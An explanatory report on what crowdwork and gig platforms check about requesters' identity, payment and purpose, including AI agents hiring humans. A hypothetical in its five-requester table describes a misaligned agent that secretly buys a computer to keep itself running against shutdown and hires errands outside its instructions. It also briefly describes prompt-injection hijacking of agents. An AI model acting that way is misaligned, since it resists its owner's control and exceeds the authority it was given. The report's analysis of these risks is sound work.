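# What crowdwork and gig platforms verify about requesters and the purposes of their tasks

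## Requesters, workers and the four things a check can establish

Crowdwork and gig platforms are websites and apps where people and companies pay strangers to do tasks. A task may take seconds (labelling a photograph) or months (building an online shop), and some tasks have to be done at a particular place, like putting up a shelf. The requester posts or orders the task and pays for it, the worker does it, and the platform connects the two, passes on the money and charges a fee. Upwork, Fiverr and Taskrabbit call the requester a client. Upwork and Fiverr call the worker a freelancer, while Taskrabbit calls the worker a Tasker.

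The platforms try to avoid becoming parties to the agreements between requesters and workers. In the *Participation Agreement* for Amazon Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks, Amazon described the site as a venue and disclaimed any responsibility for screening requesters or workers. Taskrabbit's terms of service (2024) similarly state that the client and Tasker contract with each other and that the company is not a party to the contract. Such clauses limit a platform's liability, but they don't prove that it checks nothing. Amazon kept the right to ask for information to verify a user's identity and to restrict an account it suspected of fraud or unlawful activity. A company that disclaims the duty to screen will still tend to screen for its own reasons, usually most of all because somebody might not pay.

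### One task from posting to payment

Suppose the owner of a small firm wants to hire someone on Upwork to test an app before it launches. She opens an account, but Upwork will not let her hire until she has verified her phone number, added a billing method, or both. She then writes a job post that describes the project, the skills it needs, its scope and her budget. Freelancers send proposals, and she makes one of them an offer.

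Before the work starts, the requester has to deposit the money for the project or for its first milestone (an agreed stage of the project). Upwork holds the money in escrow, which it now calls "project funds", until she accepts the work. This protects the worker against a requester who takes the work without paying, and the requester against a worker who takes the money without delivering.

Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* describes the remaining steps. The freelancer submits the finished test report, and the client has 14 days to approve it, ask for changes or request a refund. If she does nothing, Upwork releases the money. The freelancer can then withdraw it after a five-day security hold, which Upwork says protects against fraud and chargebacks (card payments that the bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them).

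Once a requester has funded a job, the worker can get paid without the requester doing anything more. Fiverr completes an order automatically after 72 hours without a response, and Mechanical Turk approved work by default after 30 days. A requester who never reads the result therefore looks much the same to the platform as one who was satisfied but too busy to respond.

### Four kinds of platform

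Mechanical Turk was the best-known marketplace for microtasks. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), written by someone who once relied on the site as a full-time job, reports that Amazon launched it in 2005 and that more than 500,000 workers had signed up at one time. Each task, called a Human Intelligence Task or HIT, was a single self-contained question, such as what a picture shows. Most HITs paid a few cents, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*. Requesters typically bought credit in advance. A worker chose a HIT from a list and submitted an answer, which the requester then approved or rejected. Requesters could also host the pages workers saw on their own servers instead of Amazon's, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*.

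Amazon Mechanical Turk stood out because it offered an API, an interface that let a requester's software use the platform without a person visiting the website. A company could write a program that sent out thousands of tasks and collected the answers, with human judgement as one step in the process. Amazon advertised this as "Human intelligence through an API".

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026 and shut it down permanently on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject pending work, and Amazon would refund their unused credit by 30 November. This report therefore describes the platform's rules in the past tense, but they still matter because no other service for hiring people through software ran for as long.

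Upwork and Fiverr deal in freelance projects, which are larger, better paid and usually involve some conversation. On Upwork, the requester typically writes a job post and workers respond to it. Fiverr freelancers usually advertise fixed packages, called Gigs, and a client chooses one and pays at checkout, though clients can also post a brief and wait for offers. Because an Upwork job post is public, software or staff can read it before anyone takes the job. In an ordinary Fiverr order, the public text is the freelancer's advertisement, and what the requester wants may appear only in private messages and attached files.

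Taskrabbit is a marketplace for local errands such as furniture assembly, moving, cleaning and small repairs. The client chooses a Tasker by price, skills and reviews, and the two settle the details in a chat. Because Taskers enter clients' homes, Taskrabbit focuses its vetting on them. It advertises that every Tasker passes a background check before joining, and its home page mentions no such check on clients. Amazon also focused on vetting workers. The *FAQs* for Mechanical Turk explained identity verification for workers, and a worker who failed it could not take part.

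The newest kind of platform is a marketplace built for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions, such as posting a job, with little or no step-by-step direction. One such marketplace, RentAHuman, opened in February 2026. It describes a process that any Upwork client would recognize: state the task and the proof required, choose a person, review the proof, and release the payment from escrow. On RentAHuman, though, an agent can choose the person. The agent connects through an API or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI agents to outside services. An ordinary API usually requires a programmer to write code for each service, while MCP gives the agent a standard way to find out what a service offers and use it. People can also post tasks through the website.

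Early listings on RentAHuman included $100 to stand in a crowded spot with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and a request to collect a registered package from a post office. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described both and said the site was probably a gimmick. By December 2026 the company was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists data collection for robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat among the company's live deployments.

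Agents can also reach kinds other than this last one. Upwork (2026) opened its own MCP connection in August, after noticing agents trying to log in and hire on their users' behalf.

### Four questions about a requester

Almost everything a platform does to check a requester is an attempt to answer one of these questions:

1. Who holds the account?
2. Is the money good?
3. What does the task text ask the worker to do?
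4. Who or what is deciding now?

An identity check is any step meant to show who holds an account by tying it to a named person or company. Checks range from a code sent to a phone to a government ID with a live selfie. People in the business often call them KYC, for "know your customer". Strictly, KYC means the identity checks that financial rules require of firms that hold or move money, and a platform that uses an outside payment company may leave some of that work to it. So even if one of the companies involved does KYC, it may be that none of them has done it on the requester.

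Such a check applies only to the moment it is done. A person who passes it can later sell or lend the account, or connect an AI agent to it. Amazon forbade Mechanical Turk users to let "any other person or entity" request tasks through their accounts, and Taskrabbit holds users responsible for everything that happens under their passwords, authorised or not. These rules establish who is responsible after a handover, but they don't detect one. Even when the right person is still using the account, a confirmed name doesn't show what they are using it for.

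Platforms have the strongest commercial reason to check whether a requester's payment will go through. A verified payment method is a card or account that the platform has confirmed it can charge. This makes it more likely that the worker will get paid, but it doesn't prove who is using the card or account. A stolen card works until its owner or the bank notices, and a company card works for the finance director, her assistant and any software that has the login.

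The task text is the one thing a platform can inspect directly. In content screening, software, staff or workers' reports compare the wording with the platform's rules. This can catch a requester who openly asks for something forbidden, regardless of who they are or whether their payment card is valid. It can't establish the purpose, meaning what the requester wants the result for. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), a study of RentAHuman, notes that workers see a description of the task but not the objective behind it. The platform often sees little more. An estate agent and a burglar could both post the task "Photograph the entrance of this building." None of the four questions covers purpose, so a platform has to infer it from the answers to those questions or ask the requester, who may lie.

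The remaining question is who or what is deciding now. Platforms have no routine check for this comparable to a phone code or a card authorisation, and for a long time they could do without one. Taskrabbit's terms allow for a "Client Agent", someone the client has authorised to book a task or be present while it is done, and treat that person's instructions as the client's own. This is sensible enough when the agent is a husband or an office manager, because if anything goes wrong, both the client and the agent can explain what they meant. It is less clear what the arrangement means when the booking is made by software that chose the task itself.

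When a client uses Upwork's connection to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, Claude drafts the job post, the client confirms it from her own account, and Upwork sends her to its website to fund the milestone with her own card. She decided to post the job if she read the draft and thought about it, but if she clicked "confirm" on the fortieth draft of the week without looking, then in any useful sense the software decided. The platform's records would be the same in both cases.

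Answering the fourth question would not make the other three unnecessary. A platform that knew for certain that an agent had posted a task would still not know whose agent it was or whether the task was harmful, since many agents do routine, legitimate tasks.

### Five requesters

The value of a check depends on which cases it can tell apart, so the table below sets out five fixed cases. They differ in who is deciding and in whether anyone means harm. In the cases that involve an agent, the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The task in all five is to collect a registered package from the post office downtown, and is borrowed from the early RentAHuman listing. The reasons in the last column are invented.

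| Requester | Who holds the account | Who or what is deciding | Why the requester wants the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest person | That person | That person | She works during post office hours |
| A dishonest person | That person | That person | He ordered goods with a stolen card and wants someone else's face at the counter |
| An agent doing what its principal asked | The honest principal | The agent, within its instructions | The principal told it to get her post collected |
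| An agent serving a dishonest principal | The dishonest principal | The agent, within its instructions | The same fraud, with the hiring left to software |
| A misaligned agent with an honest principal | The honest principal, who knows nothing of the errand | The agent, outside its instructions | Told to run a small web shop, it has bought a computer on which to keep itself running if the owner switches it off |

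All five requesters can register under their real names. They can also all pay the worker with a card that works, even the man who stole a different card to buy the goods. They post identical text, and nothing is wrong with it. A platform that asked only the first three questions, and got true answers, could not tell which of the five it should serve and which it should stop.

The table also distinguishes whether a requester is automated from whether it is harmful. A rule against all agents would block the harmless third requester and allow the harmful second one. Screening for dishonest people might catch the second and fourth requesters, but it would miss the fifth because no dishonest person is involved.

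Identity checks are especially limited when the requester is a misaligned agent. A confirmed name can deter a dishonest person, because he knows the police could trace the errand to him. The principal in the last row is honest, so there is nothing to deter her from. Having her name on the account lets investigators contact her afterwards and lets the platform warn her beforehand if it suspects a problem, but it puts no pressure on the agent making the decision.

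Mehta and Deshkumar's threat model similarly distinguishes a malicious human who uses automation, an agent that acts in ways its principal did not anticipate or approve, and an agent that an outsider has hijacked by prompt injection (planting instructions in material the agent reads). The hijacked agent has no separate row above because it belongs with the misaligned one. The two look alike to the platform, since in both cases the account holder is honest, the card is valid, and the account holder never chose the agent's aim. But the hijacked agent is controlled by a dishonest person who is not named on the account.

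## Identity checks on requesters, platform by platform

All five requesters in that table could give a platform their true name if asked, but the platforms mostly don't ask, at least at the start. According to the published rules, new requesters on Upwork, Fiverr and Taskrabbit can start talking to workers without showing a government ID, as could requesters on Mechanical Turk while it was open. Prolific, where researchers pay people to take part in surveys and experiments, is similar, but it is the only one of these platforms that asks some new requesters what they want the results for.

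Companies don't publish all their fraud controls, because scammers would avoid a check if they knew what triggered it. Their terms and help pages therefore show the minimum a requester must supply, and some requesters may be asked for more.

### Upwork

Upwork asks new clients to verify a phone number before posting a job. Each number can belong to only one account, and Upwork rejects VoIP numbers, which run over the internet and are easy to get in bulk. However, according to its hiring guide, Upwork may accept a billing method instead. The phone rule makes it harder to open many accounts but does much less to establish who the client is.

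Upwork decides when a client must go through the stronger identity check. It notifies her by email and may also show her a prompt when she signs in. It can ask for a government ID, a selfie or a video meeting, a phone number, or confirmation of her location, and some clients have to complete more than one of these steps. The client has seven days to verify her identity. If she misses the deadline, Upwork may put her account on hold until she completes the process, and during the hold she can't post jobs, message freelancers or work with them. A client who deliberately uploads a forged document faces permanent suspension, and Upwork may report her.

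Upwork's terms of service allow broader checks. *Identity and Location Verification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the clause as of July 2026. Upwork may verify any account at registration and periodically afterwards, against outside databases or official documents. The documents may have to confirm the user's identity, location and "your ability to act on behalf of your business on Upwork". The last item is unusual because it concerns authority. An employee with a valid passport may have no right to hire anyone for the firm. The clause permits these checks but doesn't require them, and Upwork doesn't publish how often it checks clients.

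It is also unclear what Upwork compares a client's ID with. *Verify your identity as an Enterprise client*, written for Upwork's large corporate customers, gives the fullest account. The country on the client's profile should match the country of the ID, the profile photo should show how the client looks now, and the names on the client's tax forms and withdrawal method should match the name on the ID. Some of these requirements seem to come from the rules for freelancers, since the page also warns clients that they may lose the ability to submit proposals and withdraw money, which clients don't do. A copy of another Upwork help page, *Verify your identity as a client*, on a software test site tells clients to make the name on their payment method match their ID, but the client page on Upwork's own help site doesn't include this instruction. If Upwork does compare the two names, the check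 links the person in the photo to the person paying.

The time before the verification notice arrives matters more than the seven days after it. Suppose a client signs up on a Monday with a working mobile number and a company card, and posts a job telephoning 40 local firms to find out who approves their invoices. This could be market research or preparation for sending those people fake invoices. Upwork charges nothing for the post and reports that most clients hire within three days, so she may well have a freelancer by Thursday and a finished list by Friday. If the notice comes the following Monday, she has another week to respond. If she ignores it, Upwork may put the account on hold, two weeks after she joined and ten days after she got the list. ConductAtlas notes that Upwork may restrict some features during verification, but she would already have the list by then.

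In its transparency report for 2025, Upwork (2026) describes automated checks at account creation, job posting and messaging. A client marked as high-risk must complete extra verification before interacting with freelancers. According to the report, the models and rules used for these checks handled nearly 3.1 million suspected scam cases during the year and prevented about 553,600 scam jobs from being published, roughly one for every four jobs that users posted. Offers from malicious client accounts fell by more than 91 percent.

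Those figures are some evidence that a platform can achieve a lot by choosing whom to check. But they come from Upwork itself and omit any malicious client its systems didn't recognize. Upwork built these models to combat scams, which on a hiring site are mostly fake jobs that end in a request for the freelancer's money or bank details. The woman who wants the list of invoice approvers pays promptly and asks only for the list, so a scam model would probably classify her as a good customer. The report gives the growth in identity-verified freelancers, 22 percent, but no corresponding figure for clients.

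Upwork says freelancers browsing jobs can see whether a client has verified their payment method, and it advises freelancers to check the client's hire rate, reviews and account history as well. Its guide to scams lists some warning signs, such as several open jobs with no money spent. All of this concerns whether the client can pay and how they have treated freelancers before. The guide mentions identity-verified profiles for freelancers and payment verification for clients. Upwork also advises clients to leave their company's name, website and full address out of job posts, to protect privacy and keep conversations on the platform, so a freelancer who wants to look a client up before applying may have nothing to search for.

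### Fiverr

Fiverr requires even less at the start. According to its *Verify your identity*, customers can open an account without verification, though Fiverr may ask some of them for it later. A client who registers with an email address can browse freely. The first check comes when she tries to contact another user and, according to Fiverr's *Phone verification*, has to enter a code sent to her phone. As on Upwork, each phone number can be used for only one account, and internet numbers don't work.

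As a troubleshooting tip, Fiverr says that clients who have trouble with the phone check can log out and sign back in through a Google, Apple or Facebook account, without giving Fiverr a phone number. Freelancers can't do this. In effect, Fiverr accepts an account with another large company in place of its own phone check. That company may have asked for a phone number, but not on Fiverr's behalf.

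Fiverr uses a full ID check mostly on freelancers. The user photographs a physical document and takes a selfie. Software from an outside provider tests whether the document is an official ID and whether the selfie is authentic, then compares the two images. The check links a face to a document, but it doesn't link either to a payment card. Fiverr warns that it can't guarantee that even freelancers who have passed are who they claim to be.

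A Fiverr user who gets a verification notice has 14 days to respond. The only penalty the verification pages give for missing the deadline is losing the ability to sell on Fiverr, which doesn't affect a client who has never sold anything. Fiverr's *Our Community Standards* also forbids misleading false identities, and forged documents when the company asks for verification, so a client who lies is breaking a rule.

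Telesign, which supplies Fiverr's phone verification, reports that Fiverr also uses Telesign's risk scoring, which draws on fraud data from many companies, to judge how risky it is to accept a new user. The client can't see this check. Telesign is advertising its own product, but the method is plausible, because a phone number recently used in fraud is a good reason to look more closely at a new user. The scoring would help much less with someone who has had the same phone contract for years and has a bad purpose for the first time.

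Freelancers learn little from these checks. Fiverr never displays a client's phone number, and its verification pages don't describe any badge or notice showing freelancers that a client has proved her identity.

### Taskrabbit

Taskrabbit's terms require every user, client or Tasker, to register with accurate information, such as a name, business name, mailing address, email address and phone number. Users also promise that their profile will show an up-to-date photo and their legal name as it appears on their government ID. Taskrabbit doesn't seem to verify these details for clients, because its terms describe identity and background checks in a section on Taskers and have no matching section on clients.

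Taskrabbit's privacy policy allows it to run identification and criminal background checks on "Users", where applicable and where local law permits, and in the terms of service that word includes clients. *How Do I Verify My Identity?* explains how to photograph an ID and a face in the app, but doesn't specify which kind of user will need to. Taskrabbit may well check some clients, but it doesn't publish what would prompt a check or how long a client would have to respond.

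Taskrabbit's terms are clearer about keeping people out. The company can refuse to complete a registration if it decides that the person may threaten the platform's safety. Anyone it has suspended may not open another account under a different name, even on someone else's behalf, but this rule will be hard to enforce if Taskrabbit hasn't checked the original name against an ID.

Taskrabbit vets Taskers because they visit clients' homes. Those visits are also a reason to vet clients, because the Tasker arrives alone at an address the client chose. Clients choose among people who have passed a background check, but a Tasker can judge a client only by the profile the client filled in and by their chat.

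### Mechanical Turk

Amazon linked the account of each requester, the person posting tasks on Mechanical Turk, to either an ordinary Amazon customer account or an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, instead of building a separate identity system. Whatever Amazon knew about the requester from the linked account carried over. Under the agreement, requesters could not register with several such accounts or use a name that falsely suggested a connection with another person or company.

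CloudResearch, which provided researchers with software for running studies on Mechanical Turk, published a guide to signing up through AWS. The requester entered her personal details and a credit or debit card. Amazon might then phone her and ask her to key in a PIN shown on her computer screen, which confirmed that the person at the screen could also answer the phone. She then chose a free plan, linked the AWS account to her requester account, and created access keys that let software post tasks for her. CloudResearch estimated that the process took ten to fifteen minutes, and it did not require her to show an ID.

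Amazon's Mechanical Turk agreement disclaimed responsibility for screening requesters or workers, but it let the company ask for proof of identity. The company could also limit the money going through an account, partly according to how well it had verified the account's details. Requesters had to declare that they were not on any list of sanctioned parties.

In early 2020 Amazon described its methods in more detail in a Mechanical Turk post, *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*. Amazon promised that "all users are validated", but every example of identity checking in the post concerned workers. For requesters, the post mainly described how Amazon monitored their conduct. Software looked for unusual activity, and staff investigated workers' reports. Amazon checked whether requesters who rejected or blocked an unusually large number of workers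 were treating them unfairly. It removed tasks with adult content that lacked the required label, and suspended the requester's account after more than one violation. Investigators reviewed 99 percent of flagged activity within 18 hours, though many microtasks took only a minute.

Amazon may have checked requesters more than its agreement stated. Behind the Enemy Lines' *Why was my Amazon Mechanical Turk registration denied?* (2017), a blog post, argues that a company that pays workers takes on KYC duties, and that Amazon probably turned away people whose identity it couldn't confirm. The author assumed that Amazon had developed its identity checks first in the countries where requesters lived, and suggested that a refused worker might do better by registering as a requester first. The post makes clear that this was informed guesswork. If it was right, Amazon could have been matching requesters'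 details against records without asking them for a document.

### Prolific

Prolific's *Account approval and verification* describes a different kind of check, made before a requester can add money or publish a study. Prolific must approve the account, and the researcher must verify her email address. Approval should be automatic if she signs up with an email address from a university or other institution that has used Prolific before. If the institution is new, Prolific reviews the account. A researcher with a personal address, such as Gmail, has to write to the support team with her institution (if she has one), the types of study she wants to run and the aim of her research.

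Prolific is the only one of the five platforms whose sign-up rules include a question about purpose. It asks the people it knows least about, and they can answer however they like. The answer still gives Prolific something to compare with the tasks they publish, for example if a researcher writes that she studies consumer habits and then asks people to photograph the locks on their office doors. Prolific does not state in its published procedure whether anyone makes this comparison.

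For most academics, Prolific checks only the domain of their email address. A professor passes this check, as does a first-year student or anyone with access to the professor's mailbox. Prolific relies on the university to know who its account holders are, much as Fiverr relies on Google. The university probably knows more about them than Google does, since it has usually met them. But it issued the addresses for email, and it doesn't know when someone uses one to hire people on Prolific.

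Prolific doesn't ask researchers for a government ID or a selfie when approving them, and its approval procedure doesn't state the grounds for rejection.

### What the same platforms ask of workers

Prolific checks participants more strictly than researchers, who may need only a university email address. According to Prolific's *Verification and Onboarding Guide*, a new participant needs a photo ID, a mobile number and a PayPal account, all from the country where she lives, and she has to be in that country when she uses the site. Her name must be exactly the same on the ID, the Prolific account and the PayPal account. If it differs on PayPal, perhaps because she still uses her maiden name there, Prolific puts her account on hold. If the date of birth or gender on her ID doesn't match what she entered when she joined the waiting list, Prolific bans her permanently. The support team can't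 make exceptions.

On Upwork, clients and freelancers get more similar notices, but freelancers can get one for more reasons. Upwork may ask a freelancer to verify her identity when she is new, when she applies for jobs open only to people in the United States, when it detects a mismatch, or as a periodic check. The names on her ID, tax information and withdrawal method must match. If she doesn't comply, she can't apply for work or withdraw her earnings, and Upwork deletes her open proposals. She can also verify her identity voluntarily and get a profile badge by paying 35 Connects, the tokens freelancers spend to apply for jobs.

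Fiverr keeps new freelancers' Gigs out of its catalog until they complete the required verification, and some have to pay for their own ID check (Fiverr, *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer*). Taskrabbit requires an identity check for every Tasker (*Identity Verification Process*). Taskers in the United States also undergo a search of criminal records and sex offender databases (Taskrabbit, *Overview of Trust and Safety*). On Mechanical Turk, each worker in the United States completed a tax interview and supplied official identification, which Amazon reviewed individually.

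The checks on workers also have gaps. Fiverr's *How to verify your personal and business information* asks freelancers to declare whether they use the site as part of their main job. Those who answer yes have to provide an ID, while those who answer no finish that step with a phone number and a security question. The depth of the check at this step therefore depends on the freelancer's own answer, although Fiverr may still ask for an ID separately.

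### Why the scrutiny falls on the people who get paid

Much of the difference between checks on workers and checks on requesters arises because workers receive money and requesters spend it. Tax authorities want to know about workers' income. Stripe, Taskrabbit's payment company, re-verifies account holders every year in certain countries to prepare tax documents, and again whenever its KYC requirements change, according to Taskrabbit's *Stripe Identity Verification*. Payouts also give platforms leverage, since a freelancer who is owed money has a strong reason to provide identification, while a client who has not yet spent anything can hire somebody elsewhere.

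EU law also requires platforms to identify the people who do the work, but not those who order it. The tax directive DAC7, which took effect in 2023, makes platforms collect and verify details about people and companies that earn money through them, and report those earnings to the tax authorities. It covers sellers of goods, people who rent out property or vehicles, and people who provide personal services. The last group includes anyone who does task-based work at a user's request, online or in person, so it covers a freelancer or a Tasker living in the EU. The platform has to obtain a name, an address and usually a tax number, along with a date of birth for an individual. If these details are still missing after two reminders and at least 60 days, the platform must close the account or withhold payment.

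Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to online marketplaces generally since February 2024. It covers traders, which are people or companies that offer goods or services to consumers in the EU in the course of business. Before a trader can use the platform to make such offers, the platform must obtain their contact details, a copy of an identity document or its electronic equivalent, payment account details and any trade register number. It must also make its best efforts to find out whether the information is reliable. Platforms that are small businesses are exempt. As a result of these rules, EU consumers on Fiverr may see the name, address, email address and phone number of a freelancer who has registered as a trader, but the freelancer gets no corresponding right to see who the consumer is.

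The INFORM Consumers Act, in force in the United States since June 2023, is often mentioned alongside these two but covers less. Like the European rules, it focuses on sellers. It requires online marketplaces to collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of high-volume sellers of new or unused consumer products, meaning those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over twelve months. It doesn't cover people who sell labor, so it doesn't explain why Upwork or Taskrabbit checks its workers.

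Verifying sellers rather than buyers makes sense for goods. A fake phone charger might start a fire in the buyer's home, and the buyer needs an address for complaints. When labor is for sale, the buyer can also be the source of danger, because the buyer decides what the worker will do. That work may hurt the worker or someone who has never used the platform. DAC7, Article 30 and the INFORM Act don't cover this risk because they were written to address undeclared income, unsafe products and stolen goods.

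Marketplaces can check buyers as well as sellers. Vestiaire Collective, which sells second-hand designer fashion, verifies buyers of high-value items, professional sellers, and individual sellers who receive €2,500 or more within a year. It attributes these checks to financial regulations and its know-your-customer (KYC) process.

### The case for asking buyers less

A platform that checked every client as Prolific checks its participants would lose some clients. Upwork says it raised its standards in 2025 "while maintaining a smooth path for legitimate work" and plans to reduce friction further. If most clients hire within three days, even a one-day delay for an ID review would lengthen hiring considerably. Most of the clients delayed would be harmless, and freelancers who depend on them would lose work too.

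The checks also cost money. Fiverr charges some new freelancers a one-time fee because its verification partner charges for the service. A freelancer may accept this as a cost of setting up a business, but a similar fee would noticeably raise the bill for a client who wants one small logo. If the platform paid the fee instead, it could lose much of what it earns on the order.

Privacy is the argument against requiring ID from every client that deserves the most weight. europe-consommateurs.eu's *Requiring proof of identity to validate a purchase* explains that online merchants selling to customers in France may ask a card buyer for proof of identity but can't insist on it. The French data protection authority says a merchant shouldn't request the cardholder's identity if the transaction doesn't need it. Storing identity documents is also a risk in itself. Upwork deletes its copy of a client's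 ID after 30 days, but its outside provider keeps ID images for up to a year and selfies for up to three years. Requiring every client to upload a passport would create a large collection of passports, mostly from people hiring for ordinary work such as building a website.

These are good arguments against checking every requester's identity, but weaker ones against checks for particular kinds of task. The French guidance depends on what the transaction needs, and a platform that sends a worker into a stranger's home, or to a post office to sign for a package, has a better claim to need the client's identity than a shop selling shoes. Vestiaire Collective already bases its checks on buyers on what they are buying. A gig platform could do the same with tasks, requiring extra identification from a client who wants a package collected but not from one who wants a logo. The published rules of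 these five platforms don't tie a requester's identity check to the task. Upwork comes closest with its extra verification for high-risk clients, but this mainly concerns the risk that the client will cheat the freelancer.

### The rules side by side

In the table, "always" means the check happens before the requester can hire, send a message or publish a task, depending on the platform. "When asked" means the company may require the check of some requesters. The "not found" column lists things that don't appear in the terms and help pages discussed above, though a company may do some of them without saying so publicly.

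| Platform | Always | When asked | Not found in published rules | What the worker is shown about the requester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk (past rules) | An Amazon or AWS account; on the AWS route, personal details and a payment card | A PIN by telephone; further information to verify identity | A routine government ID or selfie check for requesters | Not found |
| Upwork | A phone number before posting, according to one help page; a phone number, a billing method or both before hiring, according to another | Government ID, selfie or video call, phone number, location; seven days to comply, then a possible hold | A fixed point at which every client must show ID; an identity badge for clients | Whether the payment method is verified, hire rate, reviews, account history |
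| Fiverr | A phone number before the first message, for clients who register by email; no phone number with a Google, Apple or Facebook login | Verification of "some" customers, mostly described for freelancers | A deadline or penalty that would affect a client who doesn't sell | Never the client's phone number; no identity badge found |
| Taskrabbit | Accurate contact details; a promise to use a legal name and a current photo | Identification and criminal checks, which the privacy policy allows for users in general | What would trigger a check on a client; any routine comparison of her name with an ID | Not found |
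| Prolific | Account approval and a verified email address | For personal email addresses: institution if any, types of study, aim of the research | A government ID or selfie for researchers; a later comparison of studies with the stated aim | Not found |

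## Payment checks and what a working card proves

Some of the rules in that table accept a payment card in place of an identity check. This is somewhat reasonable, because a bank has usually identified the cardholder. But the bank shares almost none of what it knows about that person, and the platform gets little more than a yes or no about the account.

### One $25 charge, step by step

Suppose a requester wants to pay a stranger $25 to run an errand. She enters her card number, expiry date, billing address and security code. The platform usually passes these to a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for merchants. The processor may send a request for zero dollars, or for a small temporary charge, to see whether the card works. If it does, the platform learns that the card account exists and is open, but almost nothing about the person who entered the details.

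When she places the order, the processor sends an authorisation request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer sees the amount, the merchant's name and the type of business. It checks that the account has enough money or credit, and its fraud software compares the charge with the cardholder's usual spending. Approval is therefore evidence about the account and this charge. In an ordinary authorisation, the issuer doesn't send the platform the name and address it holds for the cardholder, and the platform doesn't send the issuer the text of the task.

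The issuer can also compare the numbers in the billing address with its records (mainly in the United States, Canada and the UK) and check the security code. A match on both shows that the payer knows where the cardholder lives and has seen the card or a copy of its details.

Cardholder authentication is the only step meant to establish who is paying at that moment. In the usual system, 3-D Secure, the issuer can ask the cardholder to approve the charge, typically in her banking app with a fingerprint or PIN. EU law requires this kind of approval for many online payments, and the cardholder must supply two of three kinds of proof: something she knows, something she has and something she is. The United States has no general requirement like this, so platforms there mostly use 3-D Secure when they think the risk justifies the interruption. Using it also protects them financially, because once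 the issuer has authenticated the cardholder, the issuer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent charge instead of the platform.

A $25 errand may be exempt from the EU authentication requirement. Payment firms can skip authentication for online payments of up to €30 until the payments since the last authentication total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which limit the firm applies. They can also skip it for larger payments they judge low-risk. A charge that the merchant starts later, under an agreement the cardholder has already approved, doesn't need authentication either. So a cardholder might authenticate on the day she saves her card and then not be asked again for months. If she connects an AI agent to the account in the meantime, the bank may never ask her about the agent's purchases.

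The platform then takes the money and, if it uses escrow, holds it. It now knows which account funded which job. To release the money, it mainly needs information about the worker so that it knows where to send the payment. It learns nothing more about the requester except that she approved the work or let the deadline pass.

The last possible step is a chargeback, which the cardholder can request if she didn't authorise the payment or didn't get what she paid for. Card networks often allow about four months for this. A chargeback can be a platform's first sign that the cardholder and the account user are different people, and it comes long after the worker has finished the errand.

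A chargeback also requires somebody to dispute the charge. Of the five requesters who wanted a package from the post office, four paid with their own cards for something they wanted. The fifth, the honest shop owner whose agent went outside its instructions, might notice a charge she didn't recognise and phone her bank. On Upwork that could put her account at risk. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes a clause in which clients agree not to ask for a chargeback "for any reason", with any such request treated as a material breach.

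### How each platform holds the money

According to Upwork, an "unverified" label on a client's payment method can mean that the client hasn't completed verification or that a previously working method has a problem, such as an expired card. A client can hire while verification is under way, but until it is complete, Upwork can't process payments to the freelancer and withholds its payment protection for hourly work. The label helps a freelancer decide whether to start work. It isn't meant to show who the client is, though a freelancer could easily read "verified" that way.

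Upwork's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, authorise the company to confirm that users own their "financial accounts". If Upwork did this for a client's card, it would link the account holder to the cardholder, which an ordinary card authorisation doesn't do. The clause allows this check but doesn't commit Upwork to making it.

A separate Upwork subsidiary holds the money for fixed-price work. It is now called Payment Escrow Inc., formerly Upwork Escrow Inc., according to Upwork's *What to know about the Payment Escrow Inc. name change*. California licenses it as an internet escrow agent. Under California law, such a company holds money for a sale of property or services until a specified event happens, then delivers it to the party due to receive it. On Upwork, that event is usually the client's approval or the end of the review period.

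This protects workers well against requesters who never intended to pay. Upwork warns freelancers that it can't help them recover payment for a milestone the client didn't fund in advance. If the client funded it but refuses to release the money, Upwork can help settle the dispute, and one condition is that the work matches the milestone's description. A dispute therefore gives someone a reason to compare the task text with the result, a reason that is missing when a client with a harmful purpose pays on time.

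The *Escrow Services* entry in Law Insider's collection of contract clauses reproduces older Upwork terms under which users agreed to use escrow only for business, not for personal, family or household purposes. Amazon's agreement for Mechanical Turk similarly limited requesters to business, commercial or research purposes. These categories are broad enough to include collecting the names of people who approve invoices, whether the client plans to sell them software or defraud them.

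Amazon Mechanical Turk would refund unspent prepaid credit only to the payment method used to buy it, and requesters couldn't transfer the credit, resell it or redeem it for cash. This made the credit unattractive to someone trying to get cash from a stolen card. Credit bought from a bank account might not be available immediately, presumably because a bank debit can fail after it appears to have gone through. Amazon could also limit an account's transactions because of pending or possible chargebacks.

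Requesters whom Amazon approved could instead pay through an AWS invoice after the work was done. Amazon was then in effect lending the requester money, so it had more reason to care who she was than it did with prepaid credit. Under the agreement, if Amazon shut a requester out, work already completed would count as accepted and be paid for from her balance or through her AWS bill.

Fiverr clients pay at checkout, so the card has to work before the freelancer starts. Taskrabbit normally charges the client after the Tasker has done the job, so a card that worked at booking can still fail afterward. On both platforms, a successful charge shows that the account could pay for the job, but not why the client ordered it.

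### Company cards, virtual cards and stablecoins

When an employee pays with a company card, the bank's customer is the company. The bank will have checked the company when it opened the account, and the company decided who could use the card. The platform therefore learns even less about the individual from an approval than it would with a personal card. It can ask for proof that the employee has authority to hire for the company, as Upwork's terms allow, but an approved payment doesn't provide that proof.

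A virtual card is a card number with no plastic card behind it. A bank or payment company can create one for a single supplier, employee or purchase, and the account holder can often set a spending limit. This makes virtual cards a sensible way to give an agent money. A principal who gives her agent a number with a $250 limit can lose at most $250 on that card. The platform's processor may be able to tell what type of card it is, but the type is weak evidence of who or what is paying, because businesses used virtual cards to control staff spending before they had agents.

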